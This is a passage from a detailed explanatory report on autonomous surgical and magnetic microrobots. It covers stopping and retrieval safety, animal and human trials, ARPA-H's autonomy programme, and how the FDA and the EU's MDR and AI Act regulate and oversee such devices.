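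A spinning robot also has a speed limit, called the step-out frequency. Above it, the robot can't keep pace with the magnet and stalls or moves erratically. University of Twente researchers measured this limit for a screw-shaped robot in sheep brain tissue, according to IO+'s *World-first* (2026). The limit was about 1.8 rotations per second, but it fell below 0.45 when the team pumped blood through the tissue's vessels. An operator who sped up a stuck robot to free it could therefore lose control of it. The team's model predicts the limit for different tissues after one calibration test, which would let software block unsafe speeds.

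### Finding the robot

The operator usually follows the robot on fluoroscopy, a live X-ray video. In *Synthetic X‑ray‑driven tracking and control of miniature medical devices*, Wang, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain that this is difficult because the robot is small and faint in a noisy image, and bone or metal tools can hide it. The image is also flat, so two vessels that cross on the screen may be well apart in the body. Lowering the X-ray setting makes the image noisier, so getting a clearer view may expose the patient to more radiation.

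Blood vessels barely show on X-rays without an injected dye. *Non-survival rat endovascular testbed for early-stage evaluation of untethered magnetic microrobots* used a brief dye image, taken just before the robot's release, as a reference. The ETH team similarly tracked capsules in pigs against a vessel map made beforehand. If the patient's head moves after the map is made, the robot may appear to be in the wrong vessel.

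Other methods avoid X-rays. Doppler ultrasound has tracked magnetic swarms in blood vessels, according to *Autonomous Microrobots for Spatiotemporally Active Therapeutic Delivery and Controlled Release*. Magnetic particle imaging detects the robot's iron directly, but *TriMag Microrobots* demonstrated it at seven separate positions in a model filled with pig brain tissue, which falls short of live steering.

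Even good X-ray video is slow compared with arterial blood. At 37 centimetres per second, a capsule travels 1.2 centimetres between frames at 30 frames per second, and 2.5 centimetres at 15. In a silicone copy of a patient's arteries, Landers and colleagues steered a capsule into its target branch in 53 milliseconds, which is less than two frames at the faster rate and about a fifth of the time a person needs to respond to a simple signal. By the time a supervisor reacted, the capsule would have travelled about 9 centimetres. The supervisor can check the planned route and the direction of the pull before release, but cannot correct a wrong turn as it happens.

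### What would a safe stop require?

When a surgeon stops a robotic arm, the arm can lock and hold the needle still, but an untethered robot in flowing blood has nothing to hold it in place. If the magnets lost power, the milli-spinner would stop swimming and drift downstream until the vessel became too narrow for it to pass. The hole through its middle would let some blood past, but the robot could still cause the kind of blockage it was meant to treat.

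An emergency stop for this robot should therefore keep the magnets running, which requires backup power. To hold the robot in place, it also needs a good estimate of the blood's speed. If the average flow is 25 centimetres per second and the swimming speed is 5% too low, the robot drifts 1.25 centimetres every second. Software can correct the drift while imaging shows the robot's position, but if the image freezes for three seconds, the robot drifts nearly 4 centimetres. Hovering is a poor response to a lost image, which is one of the failures that a safe stop most needs to handle.

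A mechanical hold would be more dependable. Surgeons already use balloon catheters to stop the flow in an artery briefly while they remove a clot. The same balloon could keep a lost microrobot from drifting further, though the brain tolerates an interrupted blood supply only for a short time. The Brighter Side of News' *Johns Hopkins engineers develop magnetic millirobots for targeted heart drug delivery* describes a pair of robots for the heart that use an anchor instead. One robot fixes itself in the tissue with a barbed needle, which prevents drifting but leaves a small wound, and the other docks with it to deliver a drug.

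Landers and colleagues propose dissolving the capsule as a safety mechanism. A rapidly alternating magnetic field heats the iron oxide, and the gelatine melts within 40 seconds. A capsule in the carotid would probably lodge in a smaller vessel long before then, so dissolving it could clear a blockage but not prevent a wrong turn. A blockage that short might well cause no lasting brain damage. However, melting the capsule also releases its whole dose in the wrong place, which could be dangerous with a clot-dissolving drug, and leaves metal particles for the body to clear.

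| Robot | If the magnets lose power | How it leaves the body |
|---|---|---|
| ETH capsule in an artery | Blood carries it until the vessel narrows | Dissolves when heated |
| Milli-spinner in an artery | It stops swimming and drifts | Swims upstream into a sheath, which needs working magnets |
| Twente screw in brain tissue | The tissue probably holds it | Backs out along its own channel |
| Johns Hopkins anchor in the heart | The barbs should hold it | A catheter collects it, under the proposed procedure |

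A surgical team would also need a way to retrieve the robot if the magnets did not come back on. For a robot lodged in an artery, that probably means an ordinary catheter and a specialist who can use it.

### Tests in animals and people

The ETH capsule has some of the strongest results in large animals. In live pigs, the team released capsules into the carotid artery and followed them on X-ray as they travelled through the arteries of the head in about 1.2 seconds. In a live sheep model, the team released two capsules into a fluid-filled space at the back of the brain and steered them magnetically into the fourth ventricle, a cavity deeper inside. The sheep experiment is better evidence of control because the fluid there moves slowly. Neither experiment tested treatment, but in a silicone artery, a capsule carrying a clot-dissolving drug broke up or flushed away most of a human clot within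 19 minutes.

People operated the system, and Landers and colleagues list automated navigation as future work. In other projects, software has begun to take over parts of the job. Wang, Kang and colleagues trained a network on artificial X-ray images to find the device in live animals while a person steered it remotely. Another ETH group trained microrobots to navigate by themselves in simulation, according to the European Research Council's *Teaching microrobots to dream* (2025).

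A third ETH group, led by Simone Schürle, tested a swarm of small magnetic particles that tumble in a rotating field and stir a clot-dissolving drug towards the blockage. In live pigs with clots in their kidney vessels, the combination restored blood flow over a larger area than the drug alone, according to UA.News' *Microrobots improved blood flow recovery in pig experiments*. The researchers did not follow the animals afterwards. Overseeing a swarm would also be different, since a doctor could at best watch where most of the particles went.

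A catheter-mounted version of Stanford's milli-spinner has cleared arteries in the kidneys and faces of live pigs, as *Milli-spinner thrombectomy* (2024) reports. Lu and colleagues tested the untethered version in tubes.

Human use has repeatedly taken longer than companies expected. Medical Xpress (2022) reported that Bionaut Labs, which steers a robot through the brain with magnets outside the skull, planned human trials within two years. The company was still preparing for them in April 2025, according to R&D World. The French company Robeauté was aiming for its first human trials in 2026. Swallowable robots are further ahead. Fortune (2025) reported that PillBot, which sends pictures from the digestive tract, was already in human trials. *Magnetic nanorobots in oncology*, a 2026 review, describes tests in living bodies of the kind of magnetic robots that would travel through vessels as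 still limited to animals.

Robeauté's robot would be much easier to supervise than a robot in an artery because it advances through brain tissue at only about 3 millimetres per minute. If a surgeon took two seconds to stop it, it would travel 0.1 millimetres, well within its stated accuracy of about half a millimetre.

### ARPA-H's programme

The largest recent public investment in this area is the Autonomous Interventions and Robotics programme of the US Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H). The agency launched it in November 2025, announced seven teams the following August, and has committed up to $175.3 million over five years, with payments that depend on research milestones.

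| Team | What it is building |
|---|---|
| Siemens Healthineers | A catheter robot that navigates by X-ray, using physics models and reinforcement learning |
| Philips North America | A fluid-driven steerable catheter that learns from demonstrations |
| Magnendo | A robot-held magnet that steers a guidewire |
| University of California, San Diego | A soft robot that grows through the vessels to the brain |
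| Kitware | A public simulation and testing system for the four robots above |
| Stanford University | M3bot, an untethered milli-spinner that shrinks and removes clots |
| University of California, Berkeley | A crawling robot the size of a small pen cap, for the sinuses and the brain's fluid spaces |

The first four robots are larger systems that reach into the body from outside, so staff keep a physical connection to the part inside the patient. Only Stanford and Berkeley are building microrobots. Siemens was awarded $31.1 million, according to pharmaphorum's *$31.1m ARPA-H funding for Siemens endovascular robotics*, and Magnendo can receive up to $32 million, according to MedTech Innovator's *Magnendo Awarded Up to $32M by ARPA-H*. Stanford can receive up to $27.2 million.

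Berkeley's robot has five segments and moves like an inchworm, using suction cups powered by a magnet-driven pump as feet. The robot would take tissue samples from the sinuses or relieve dangerous fluid pressure in the brain. Suction could give it a grip that a swimming robot lacks, but whether that grip holds if the robot loses power depends on the pump and valves.

Within 24 months of the awards, by about August 2028, the teams must demonstrate autonomous capabilities on a benchtop or in a biological model. Within 60 months, by about August 2031, they must demonstrate fully autonomous interventions in realistic models, animals or human cadavers, so a team could meet every milestone without treating a living patient.

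ARPA-H's *AIR Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* allows a person to open the blood vessel at the start and close it at the end, but requires the catheter robot to do everything in between without help. Human input is allowed if the robot perforates a vessel while removing a clot and has to seal the leak, and the robot must make the need clear to the staff. If a surgeon approved the plan, such a system would reach Level 4 on the LASR scale. Early milestones use remote control over a network.

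Microrobots must be able to move, sense and act, and the team must remove or eliminate them afterwards. Apadula adds in *ARPA-H Launches the Autonomous Interventions and Robotics (AIR) Program* that teams must demonstrate "safe exit strategies" as they progress from laboratory studies to large animals. These requirements address retrieval, but a robot also needs a safe state to remain in until the team retrieves it.

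The surgeon's role in Stanford's project is less clear. Stanford University's *Up to $27.2 million awarded for AI-powered micro-robot* calls M3bot autonomous, but also says that surgeons will place and guide it while physicians watch on fluoroscopy. Steering M3bot is a very different job from watching software steer it, and a surgeon who is only watching would have much less time to intervene usefully in the bloodstream.

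### The argument from access

ARPA-H argues for autonomy because most patients who need a thrombectomy, the removal of a clot from a large vessel in the brain, never get one. According to ARPA-H's *Autonomous Interventions and Robotics*, only 12% of 335,000 eligible US stroke patients receive it each year. More than half of Americans live over an hour from a hospital that can perform the operation, and there are too few trained surgeons.

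For a patient far from a specialist, the alternative to a robot is late treatment or none, so a robot could perform worse than a specialist and still help. ARPA-H estimates that each 10-minute delay adds 39 days of disability. If that rate holds, saving an hour prevents 234 days. If each additional robot failure caused ten years of disability, the robot could fail about 6 percentage points more often than the specialist before the harm cancelled out the benefit. The ten years is an assumption, but the calculation shows that access to treatment can justify a limited amount of extra risk.

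Remote control could let surgeons treat distant patients, as in the long-distance eye injection described earlier, but it wouldn't solve the shortage of surgeons. Treating every eligible patient would require about eight times as many thrombectomies as are done now, and autonomy could eventually help meet that need. But a small hospital would still need X-ray equipment, someone to open the artery and a plan for a perforated vessel. If the plan is to call a specialist, the hospital needs one available remotely during every operation.

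The case for wider access is stronger for catheter robots than for microrobots. A catheter stays where it is when the motor stops, and staff can usually withdraw it by hand. M3bot lacks that protection. Its advantage is reaching vessels that catheters cannot, which would help a different and probably smaller group of patients. It also needs external magnets and, in Stanford's design, fluoroscopy, so it may not be easier to install in a rural hospital. Ileana Hancu, who manages the programme, imagines care reaching "anywhere you can take a container of microbots", but work inside arteries would also require magnets, backup power, an imaging system and someone able to retrieve a robot that had drifted away.

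## How does the United States regulate autonomy in surgical robots?

The United States has no separate rules for autonomy in surgical robots. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell these robots, considers what a robot is for and how much harm it could do. In September 2026, the FDA published draft guidance for makers of surgical robots that excluded autonomous ones. In December, it held a workshop on how to weigh their benefits and risks.

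### Intended use, risk class and route to market

The FDA starts with a device's intended use, the general purpose for which the manufacturer sells it. The indications for use are more specific and name the patients, body parts and procedures. A company would therefore need different evidence to sell a robot for joining lymph vessels than to sell the same robot for injecting drugs under the retina.

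The FDA then assigns the device to one of three risk classes. Class I is for low-risk devices, such as ordinary hand-held forceps. Class II is for moderate-risk devices, whose risks the FDA manages through special controls, which are extra requirements for that type of device. Class III is for devices whose risks those controls can't adequately manage. Devices can reach the market by three main routes.

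| Route | What the company has to show | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | The device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, called the predicate | Usually II | ARTAS hair-harvesting robot |
| De Novo | There is no predicate, but controls can make the device reasonably safe and effective | I or II | Symani |
| Premarket approval | The device's own evidence shows that it is reasonably safe and effective | III | Excimer lasers for LASIK |

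FDA device regulation has no separate category for autonomy. When a company adds an automatic function to a robot under the 510(k) route, the FDA treats it as a change in technology and asks whether it raises different questions of safety and effectiveness. If it does, the company needs another route; otherwise, the company only has to show that the new version is as safe and effective as the predicate.

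A De Novo decision creates a new type of device, which other companies can then use as a predicate. In July 2026, the FDA (2026) created a Class II category for Johnson & Johnson's OTTAVA, a robot built into an operating table. The decision took about seven months. By contrast, a 510(k) decision on a version of the da Vinci SP robot took about two months, according to the FDA's record.

### What the FDA required of Symani

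In microsurgery, for example, the FDA (2024) authorised Symani, the robot for sewing small vessels described earlier, through the De Novo route in April 2024, almost a year after receiving the request. The authorisation covers joining, stitching and tying off vessels 0.1 to 2.5 millimetres wide in adults during free-flap surgery of the breast and limbs and lymphatic surgery of the limbs.

In its summary of the evidence, republished by the consultancy Innolitics, the FDA warns that the safety and effectiveness of the Symani robot are not established in several parts of the body, including the eye, heart and nervous system. A company would have to supply new evidence to sell Symani for retinal surgery.

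Engineers tested the Symani robot's accuracy, its delay in following the surgeon's hand, and how far its instruments travel after someone presses the stop button. It passed, but the FDA redacted the limits as confidential, so surgeons can't compare its stopping distance with another robot's. The missing figure matters little if the instruments stop when the surgeon's hand stops, but it would be one of the most useful to publish for a robot that drove a needle into the retina by itself.

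In another test, 20 experienced microsurgeons and 16 beginners stitched latex and silicone models by hand and with the robot. With the robot, the experienced surgeons placed stitches more evenly on either side of the cut (*p* = 0.02) and the beginners improved the angle of the needle (*p* < 0.01), but both groups took longer. Sixteen teams, each with a surgeon and two nurses, rehearsed using the robot so the company could look for dangerous mistakes.

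The animal evidence came from a randomised study of 24 rats. After 28 days, all the robotic joins were open, compared with 93.8% of the manual ones. Six rats died, all under the same surgeon. Five bled to death while the surgeon was clamping vessels, a step the robot doesn't perform.

The clinical evidence came from a European study that followed patients for 30 days and had no manual control group. The free-flap results below cover 31 limb surgery patients and 24 breast surgery patients.

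| Result | Limbs | Breast |
|---|---|---|
| Joins open at the first attempt | 40 of 44 | 24 of 24 |
| Switches to manual stitching after a technical problem | 4 of 36 | 1 of 13 |
| Patients needing another operation on the join within 3 days | 1 | 0 |
| Serious adverse events caused by the device | 0 | 0 |

None of the 55 patients had a serious device-related event, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%, by the calculation used earlier for animal experiments. The robot did cause one minor tissue injury, which involved a feature that let the surgeon open the instrument's tips while robotic control was paused. The company has since removed that feature. Injuries of this kind could become more common if surgeons and robots hand control back and forth more often.

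Another 70 patients had lymphatic surgery, but the FDA noted that nobody had evaluated the long-term results.

The authorisation came with 14 special controls. The manufacturer may supply Symani only to hospitals that run its training programme and make sure every user completes it. The manufacturer must also send the FDA a yearly summary of complaints, adverse events and smaller changes to the device.

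The FDA also ordered two follow-up studies, one for lymphatic surgery and one for free flaps. Both must compare robotic joins with manual ones, include novice and experienced microsurgeons, and enrol patients who represent the US population. In the European free-flap data, every patient whose race was recorded was white. The lymphatic study must check whether joins are still open after 30 days, and the free-flap study must count repeat operations.

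The company has four years from the approval of each study plan to finish enrolling patients. If the FDA approved the plans on its intended schedule, enrolment should finish by about June 2028. The studies should then compare Symani with manual surgery, which most research on the robot has not done, but US hospitals will already have used it for several years.

### Equivalence in small steps

The FDA cleared four more submissions for Symani during 2025. By the last, in November, the cleared uses included free flaps in the mouth and scalp, although in 2024 the FDA had said that safety was not established for flaps in the head and neck. The November clearance added scissors and forceps for dissecting soft tissue. According to the summary reproduced by Innolitics, the company compared the robot with an earlier version and submitted software, instrument and animal tests, but listed no new data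 from patients.

Lee and colleagues are more concerned about predicate creep than about a modest change such as new scissors on a hand-controlled robot. In predicate creep, a series of small changes produces a much more complex device, even though each version is equivalent to the last. A retinal robot might first gain a depth limit, then an automatic stop, then a function that advances the needle while the surgeon holds down a pedal. Each version would resemble the one before, although the first had no ability to advance the needle in this way.

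Small losses of safety could also add up if nobody compares the latest version with the original. Suppose, for illustration, that each test is too small to detect a rise of two percentage points in the failure rate. Five successive versions could then raise the rate from 2% to 12% without any of them failing its comparison with the version before. The FDA can stop this accumulation by deciding that a new function raises different safety questions.

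So far, there is only limited evidence for this concern. Lee and colleagues found 49 surgical robots in FDA records up to December 2023.

| LASR level | Robots | With clinical data | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 13 | da Vinci, iotaSOFT |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a water jet |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | TSolution One, which mills bone; ARTAS |
| 4 and 5 | 0 | – | – |

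The FDA had placed all 49 robots in Class II, following a precedent set in 1993 by AESOP, a robot that positions a surgical camera. Of these, 44 came through the 510(k) route and five through De Novo. The three Level 3 robots first reached the market between 2011 and 2015, and most of the 34 robots introduced since 2015 are Level 1. Predicate creep has therefore not yet produced many highly autonomous robots. None of the seven robots at Levels 2 and 3 operates on the eye.

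Nineteen of the robots (39%) came with clinical data. Robots at Levels 2 and 3 were more likely to have it, but there were only seven of them, too few to establish a pattern. The count also doesn't reflect the quality of the studies, so Symani's European study would count the same as a large randomised trial.

### The surgeon's approval as a safety measure

According to Lee and colleagues, surgeons manage the risk of current Level 2 and 3 robots by reviewing and choosing the automated actions or plans, which makes them responsible as the final decision-makers. Lee and colleagues consider this arrangement adequate for the robots now on sale but possibly not for more autonomous ones.

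A surgeon's approval may be a weak safeguard even at today's levels of autonomy, because people in the image-alignment experiments described earlier missed many of the errors they were looking for. If a manufacturer relies on that approval to control a risk, the FDA could reasonably ask for evidence that surgeons catch the relevant errors. Symani's tests with surgical teams are a possible model. For a robot that plans retinal injections, the manufacturer could insert wrong depths into some plans and count how many of those plans surgeons reject.

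A stricter option is to put the most autonomous robots in Class III. *Medical robotics* (Yang, 2017), the editorial that proposed levels of autonomy for surgery, argued that the risk of harmful malfunctions would grow as robots did more with less human oversight. The editorial suggested that some future robots might need premarket approval.

Lee and colleagues warn that this route takes more time and money, which could keep out small companies and leave behind specialties with small markets. Retinal surgery could well be one of these specialties. However, there is more reason to require strong evidence before sale for a robot that works under the retina than for one that harvests hair, and a rule that put every Level 4 robot in Class III would not account for this difference.

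### The September 2026 draft guidance

In late September 2026 the FDA published draft guidance on what it wants to see in applications to sell robotically assisted surgical devices. *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), published by Medmarc, an insurer of device companies, says this appears to be the first formal guidance on the subject from the FDA's device centre.

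The FDA's 50-page draft guidance covers system stability, the delay between hand and instrument, control of the instrument's movement and position, and the surgeon's view, according to Kelly (2026) in *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*. It also covers software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training.

Some of these requirements matter more at microscopic scale. If the surgeon's hand moves at 20 millimetres per second with 10:1 scaling, the instrument's tip moves at 2 millimetres per second. A delay of a tenth of a second then leaves the tip 200 micrometres behind its intended position, which is about three-quarters of the thickness of the central retina. An error of that size would rarely matter in abdominal surgery.

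The draft applies to teleoperated robots under the direct control or supervision of a qualified practitioner. It excludes autonomous robots, remote teleoperation and robotic catheters, although the FDA says some of the advice may also be relevant to autonomous and remotely operated systems. Teleoperation counts as remote whenever the console is outside the operating room, even if it is in the room next door.

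| Robot | Covered by the draft? |
|---|---|
| Retinal robot steered from a console beside the patient | Yes |
| The same robot steered from another building | No, because control is remote |
| Robot that follows an approved plan to insert a needle under the retina | Probably not, though a surgeon supervises it |
| Autonomous catheter robot for stroke, as in ARPA-H's programme | No |

The third case is unclear because "supervision" could describe a surgeon watching a robot work by itself, which many people would also call autonomy. A needle that advances while the surgeon holds down a pedal is even harder to classify. Cooperative control may not fit a definition that assumes teleoperation. If the final version keeps this scope, it should specify where supervised automation falls.

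Finalising the guidance is among the FDA's top priorities for the fiscal year ending in September 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. The same list includes draft guidance on generative AI and final guidance on AI-enabled devices, which covers applications to sell them and their management throughout their life cycle. FDA guidance is not legally binding, but companies generally follow it because it sets out what reviewers expect.

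RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance, bring the draft into line with its other guidance, and answer questions about animal testing and evaluation by simulation.

The last request is particularly important for microsurgery, because removed pig eyes and simulators differ from a living patient's eye. Clear advice on what each model can be used to prove would help companies avoid irrelevant tests and make it harder for them to rely on easy ones. The case for limiting cybersecurity requirements is strongest for robots without a network connection and would be much weaker for remotely operated robots, which the draft excludes.

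### The December 2026 workshop

The FDA discussed the excluded robots at a public workshop on 2 and 3 December 2026. Its announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), invited manufacturers, regulatory specialists, clinicians, patients and the public to share their experiences and views. (FDA pages now often call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI", under an executive order that changed the term across federal agencies.)

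According to Medmarc, the agenda covered four questions:

- What terms should people use for these devices?
- What are the main technical considerations?
- What are the likely benefits and risks of autonomy and remote operation?
- What should future policy take into account, including for devices still in development?

As of 5 December, the FDA had not published any conclusions from the workshop.

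The FDA describes surgical robots inconsistently. On *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a page for patients and clinicians, it says that a robotically assisted device "is not actually a robot" because it can't operate without direct human control. Yet the FDA had already cleared TSolution One, which mills bone while the surgeon watches. Slides from the FDA's device centre describe autonomous medical devices as ones that can perform certain tasks or make decisions with limited or no human intervention, and include robots with autonomous assistance features as an example.

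The slides' definition seems closer to how the machines work. It would still need to separate robots that execute the surgeon's plan from robots that make their own, because the two require different evidence. For the first kind, the company mainly has to show that the robot carries out the plan accurately and stops safely. For the second, it also has to show that the plans are good.

Remote operation and autonomy also carry different risks, although the workshop covered both. A remote surgeon can lose the connection or see a delayed image, while an autonomous robot can misinterpret a clear image. Both kinds of risk arise if a remotely operated robot loses its connection during an injection, because it must then act safely without the surgeon.

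### The discussion paper on generative AI

In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other output. It invited comments until 19 October. The paper doesn't set requirements, but the FDA official leading the work has said the aim is formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

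The paper considers applying more scrutiny the more independently a device acts, from giving information to taking action by itself, and the more serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that the FDA would treat a function that a clinician continuously supervises differently from one that acts alone.

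The FDA has not applied these axes to surgical robots, but they suit them well. The ratings below are illustrative.

| Function | Independence | Consequence of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound warning that an instrument is close to the retina | Low | Severe if the surgeon relies on it |
| Software that proposes an injection site | Moderate, because the surgeon approves it | Severe |
| Robot that selects and removes hair follicles | High within the approved area | Limited |
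| Robot that inserts a needle under the retina | High for a few seconds | Severe |

Unlike a LASR level, this scheme would take account of how much harm an error could do.

However, few surgical robots would fall under the paper as written. According to National Law Review (2026), it applies when generative AI is "integral to the device's output or functionality". Most of the laboratory retinal robots described earlier use networks that label tissue or detect a puncture, and these networks are not usually called generative AI. A system like SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, is the most likely to be covered, because one of its networks writes instructions in plain language and another turns them into movements. Whether it is covered would still depend on how the FDA defines generative methods.

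The paper's ideas about testing could apply more widely. The FDA is considering an assessment loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify, with standard tests first and then confirmation in real or realistic conditions. One form of confirmation is shadow deployment, in which software runs during normal care without affecting it. While a surgeon guides an injection by hand, for instance, software could estimate the needle's depth and choose a stopping point. Researchers could then check its choices on diseased human retinas, which pig experiments cannot provide, without letting it move the needle. They would still need other tests of how the tissue responds when the robot moves.

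Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports the more worrying suggestion, that the FDA might accept greater uncertainty before a device is sold in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A doctor can often correct a mistake in a report drafted by software, but an injury to the retina may be permanent. If a robot seriously injured 1% of patients, there would still be about a 37% chance of seeing no such injury in the first 100 operations.

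Monitoring also depends on good records. The FDA acknowledges that its reports of device problems can be incomplete, inaccurate or duplicated, and that it is often hard to tell whether the device caused an injury. Mandatory follow-up studies like Symani's would provide much better evidence, especially if they kept the robot's logs and OCT images.

Robots that keep changing after sale create another problem. SAGES (2025), a society of American surgeons, argues that the current device classes suit products with fixed functions better than ones that combine hardware and AI. The FDA can approve a plan for specified changes in advance, so that a company does not have to apply again for each one. This is sensible for small software updates, but a change that lets a robot choose its own target should probably require a new application.

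### Where device regulation meets medical practice

The FDA regulates devices but generally does not regulate how doctors practise medicine. It decides which uses a manufacturer may promote, but surgeons can usually use a marketed device for other purposes if they judge it suitable. The FDA also does not accredit surgeons' training. Hospitals decide which surgeons may use a robot, and states license doctors.

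The FDA can't certify surgeons to use Symani, but it can forbid the manufacturer from supplying the robot to hospitals that don't train their surgeons to use it. Many patients need reconstruction because of cancer, and the FDA's authorisation requires the label to state that the robot's effect on cancer outcomes is unproven.

*FDA Issues Unsupported Safety Warning Regarding Surgical Robots for Cancer Treatment* (Shapiro and Mullen, 2021) objects to this approach, arguing that the FDA once cleared such robots as general tools but now clears them for specific procedures, almost as if they were treatments responsible for long-term outcomes. The objection has some force for a robot that only follows the surgeon's hand, because much of the result depends on the surgeon. It is weaker for an autonomous robot. If the software chooses where and how deep to inject, that choice is part of the treatment,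 and a 30-day study of whether the hardware works would not be enough.

Lee and colleagues report a concern that robots at Levels 4 and 5 might count as practising medicine because they make decisions independently. They want medical societies to help regulators and engineers work out how to evaluate these robots. The FDA probably doesn't need to treat a robot as a doctor to regulate its decisions, since the software is still part of a product that a company sells. But the FDA's authority over the product would not settle which surgeons are qualified to supervise the robot or how many operations one surgeon may watch at once.

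## What do European law, other regulators and technical standards require?

Before a company can sell a surgical robot in the European Union, it has to show that the robot's benefits outweigh its risks, and an independent organisation checks the evidence. From 2 August 2028, robots whose safety depends on AI will also have to meet the AI Act's rules on human oversight. Manufacturers have to choose and justify their own maximum needle speed and stopping distance for surgery under the retina, because neither the laws nor the supporting technical standards set these limits.

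### How a robot gets its CE mark

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, divides devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, with Class III for the highest risks. No European agency decides on each robot as the FDA does. Instead, the manufacturer applies to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess devices. Once the notified body issues a certificate, the manufacturer can put a CE mark on the robot and sell it throughout the EU. (Preceyes received its mark in 2019, under the older rules.)

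The class depends on what the device does and which part of the body it touches. If several rules apply, the strictest one decides.

| Feature of the device | Class |
|---|---|
| Powered surgical instrument that stays in the body for less than an hour | Usually IIa |
| Powered device that delivers a drug in a potentially hazardous way | IIb |
| Instrument made specifically to touch the brain or spinal cord | III |
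| Powered treatment device with a diagnostic function that largely determines how it treats the patient | III |

Neuralink's needle would fall under the third row, but a retinal needle would not, because the MDR defines the central nervous system as the brain, its membranes and the spinal cord.

The last row matters most for autonomy. The MDR gives closed-loop systems and automated external defibrillators as examples. A robot that sets its own injection depth from an OCT scan arguably belongs in this row, while one that follows the surgeon's hand does not. A manufacturer could reply that the scan guides an instrument and doesn't diagnose anything, which would probably leave the robot in Class IIb. Autonomy could still raise a robot's class in Europe, whereas the FDA had put all 49 robots in Lee and colleagues' review in Class II.

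For Class IIb, the notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines the technical file of a sample device from each group. For Class III, it examines the file of every device, and the manufacturer usually has to run a study in patients.

Every device also needs a clinical evaluation, in which the manufacturer assesses the clinical data on its safety and performance. The data can come from an equivalent device, but the two devices must match closely, including in their software algorithms. The manufacturer of a robot that advances a needle by itself would therefore find it hard to rely on patient data from a hand-controlled one. This offers some protection against the predicate creep that Lee and colleagues worry about in the United States.

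In December 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing parts of this system after an evaluation found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *Medical devices*). Certificates would no longer expire after five years, and notified bodies would review them periodically instead. Manufacturers could also rely more on bench tests and computer models, and could use public information to claim equivalence to another company's device without a contract for access to that company's file (Mondaq, *MDR/IVDR*).

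Bench tests of a retinal robot would not show how diseased tissue responds. Public information may also omit important figures. For example, the US file on Symani omits the robot's stopping distance.

### When the AI Act also applies

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and that device needs an assessment by a notified body. According to OpenRegulatory's *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), most AI devices that need a notified body are high-risk, but this label does not change their class under the MDR.

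In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) narrowed the EU's definition of a safety component. Software that only assists users, improves performance or automates something unrelated to safety no longer counts as one. Software still counts if its failure would endanger someone's health.

A network that locates the pigment epithelium for a moving needle clearly meets this test, but software that sorts surgical videos after the operation does not. The preset piercing movement that De Smet and colleagues used in pigs probably falls outside the Act altogether, because the Act covers systems that infer their outputs, not those that only follow rules written by people.

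The Act's oversight duties therefore depend on whether a robot uses AI, not on whether it acts autonomously. A robot that inserts a needle into a vein without human control could fall outside these duties if its software were too simple to count as AI, though the MDR would still apply. Unlike the FDA's 2026 draft guidance, the AI Act does not exclude autonomous robots.

### Applying Article 14 to a retinal injection

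Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The manufacturer can build some oversight measures into the robot and leave others for the hospital to carry out. A separate article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

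The table applies the main demands to a robot that inserts a needle under the retina after a surgeon has approved the plan.

| The surgeon must be able to | Where this fits | Where it strains |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and spot anomalies | Training, and a test of image quality before insertion | An insertion lasts about three seconds, and the needle hides part of the tissue |
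| Stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system | Reviewing a proposed target | Being aware of the tendency may not prevent it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Layers and target marked on the OCT | Once the robot moves, its output is a movement |
| Decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output | Rejecting the plan, or finishing by hand | Nobody can reverse a puncture |
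| Stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Stopping above the retina | Inside a moving retina, a needle that halts may tear tissue |

The wording suits the planning stage and the UCLA robot's pause before injection, but it fits the insertion itself poorly, because a surgeon often can't notice an error and stop the needle before it leaves the right layer.

Article 14 can be read as requiring the surgeon to oversee the operation as a whole, with automatic safeguards acting when a person would be too slow. The text supports this reading to some extent, because it requires oversight measures only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate. A stricter reading would rule out any movement too fast for a person to interrupt. That seems too strict, since it would also forbid automatic reactions that protect patients, such as withdrawing the needle when the eye jerks.

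Manufacturers could also use the looser reading to justify a stop button that never works in time. To prevent that, a notified body could ask for test results showing that surgeons catch the errors assigned to them, as suggested earlier for the FDA. A warning about over-reliance in the training slides would be easy to add but would provide little evidence that surgeons catch those errors.

The safe state also needs to be defined for each stage, such as holding still when the instrument is above the retina and withdrawing when it is inside, so that the surgeon doesn't have to choose.

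### What applies in December 2026

Article 14 does not yet bind the makers of surgical robots. The high-risk duties for medical devices were due to start in August 2027, but the July 2026 regulation postponed them by a year because standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation did not change the wording of Article 14.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
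| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on meeting the AI Act and product laws together |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which overlapping duties manufacturers may skip |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for existing notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
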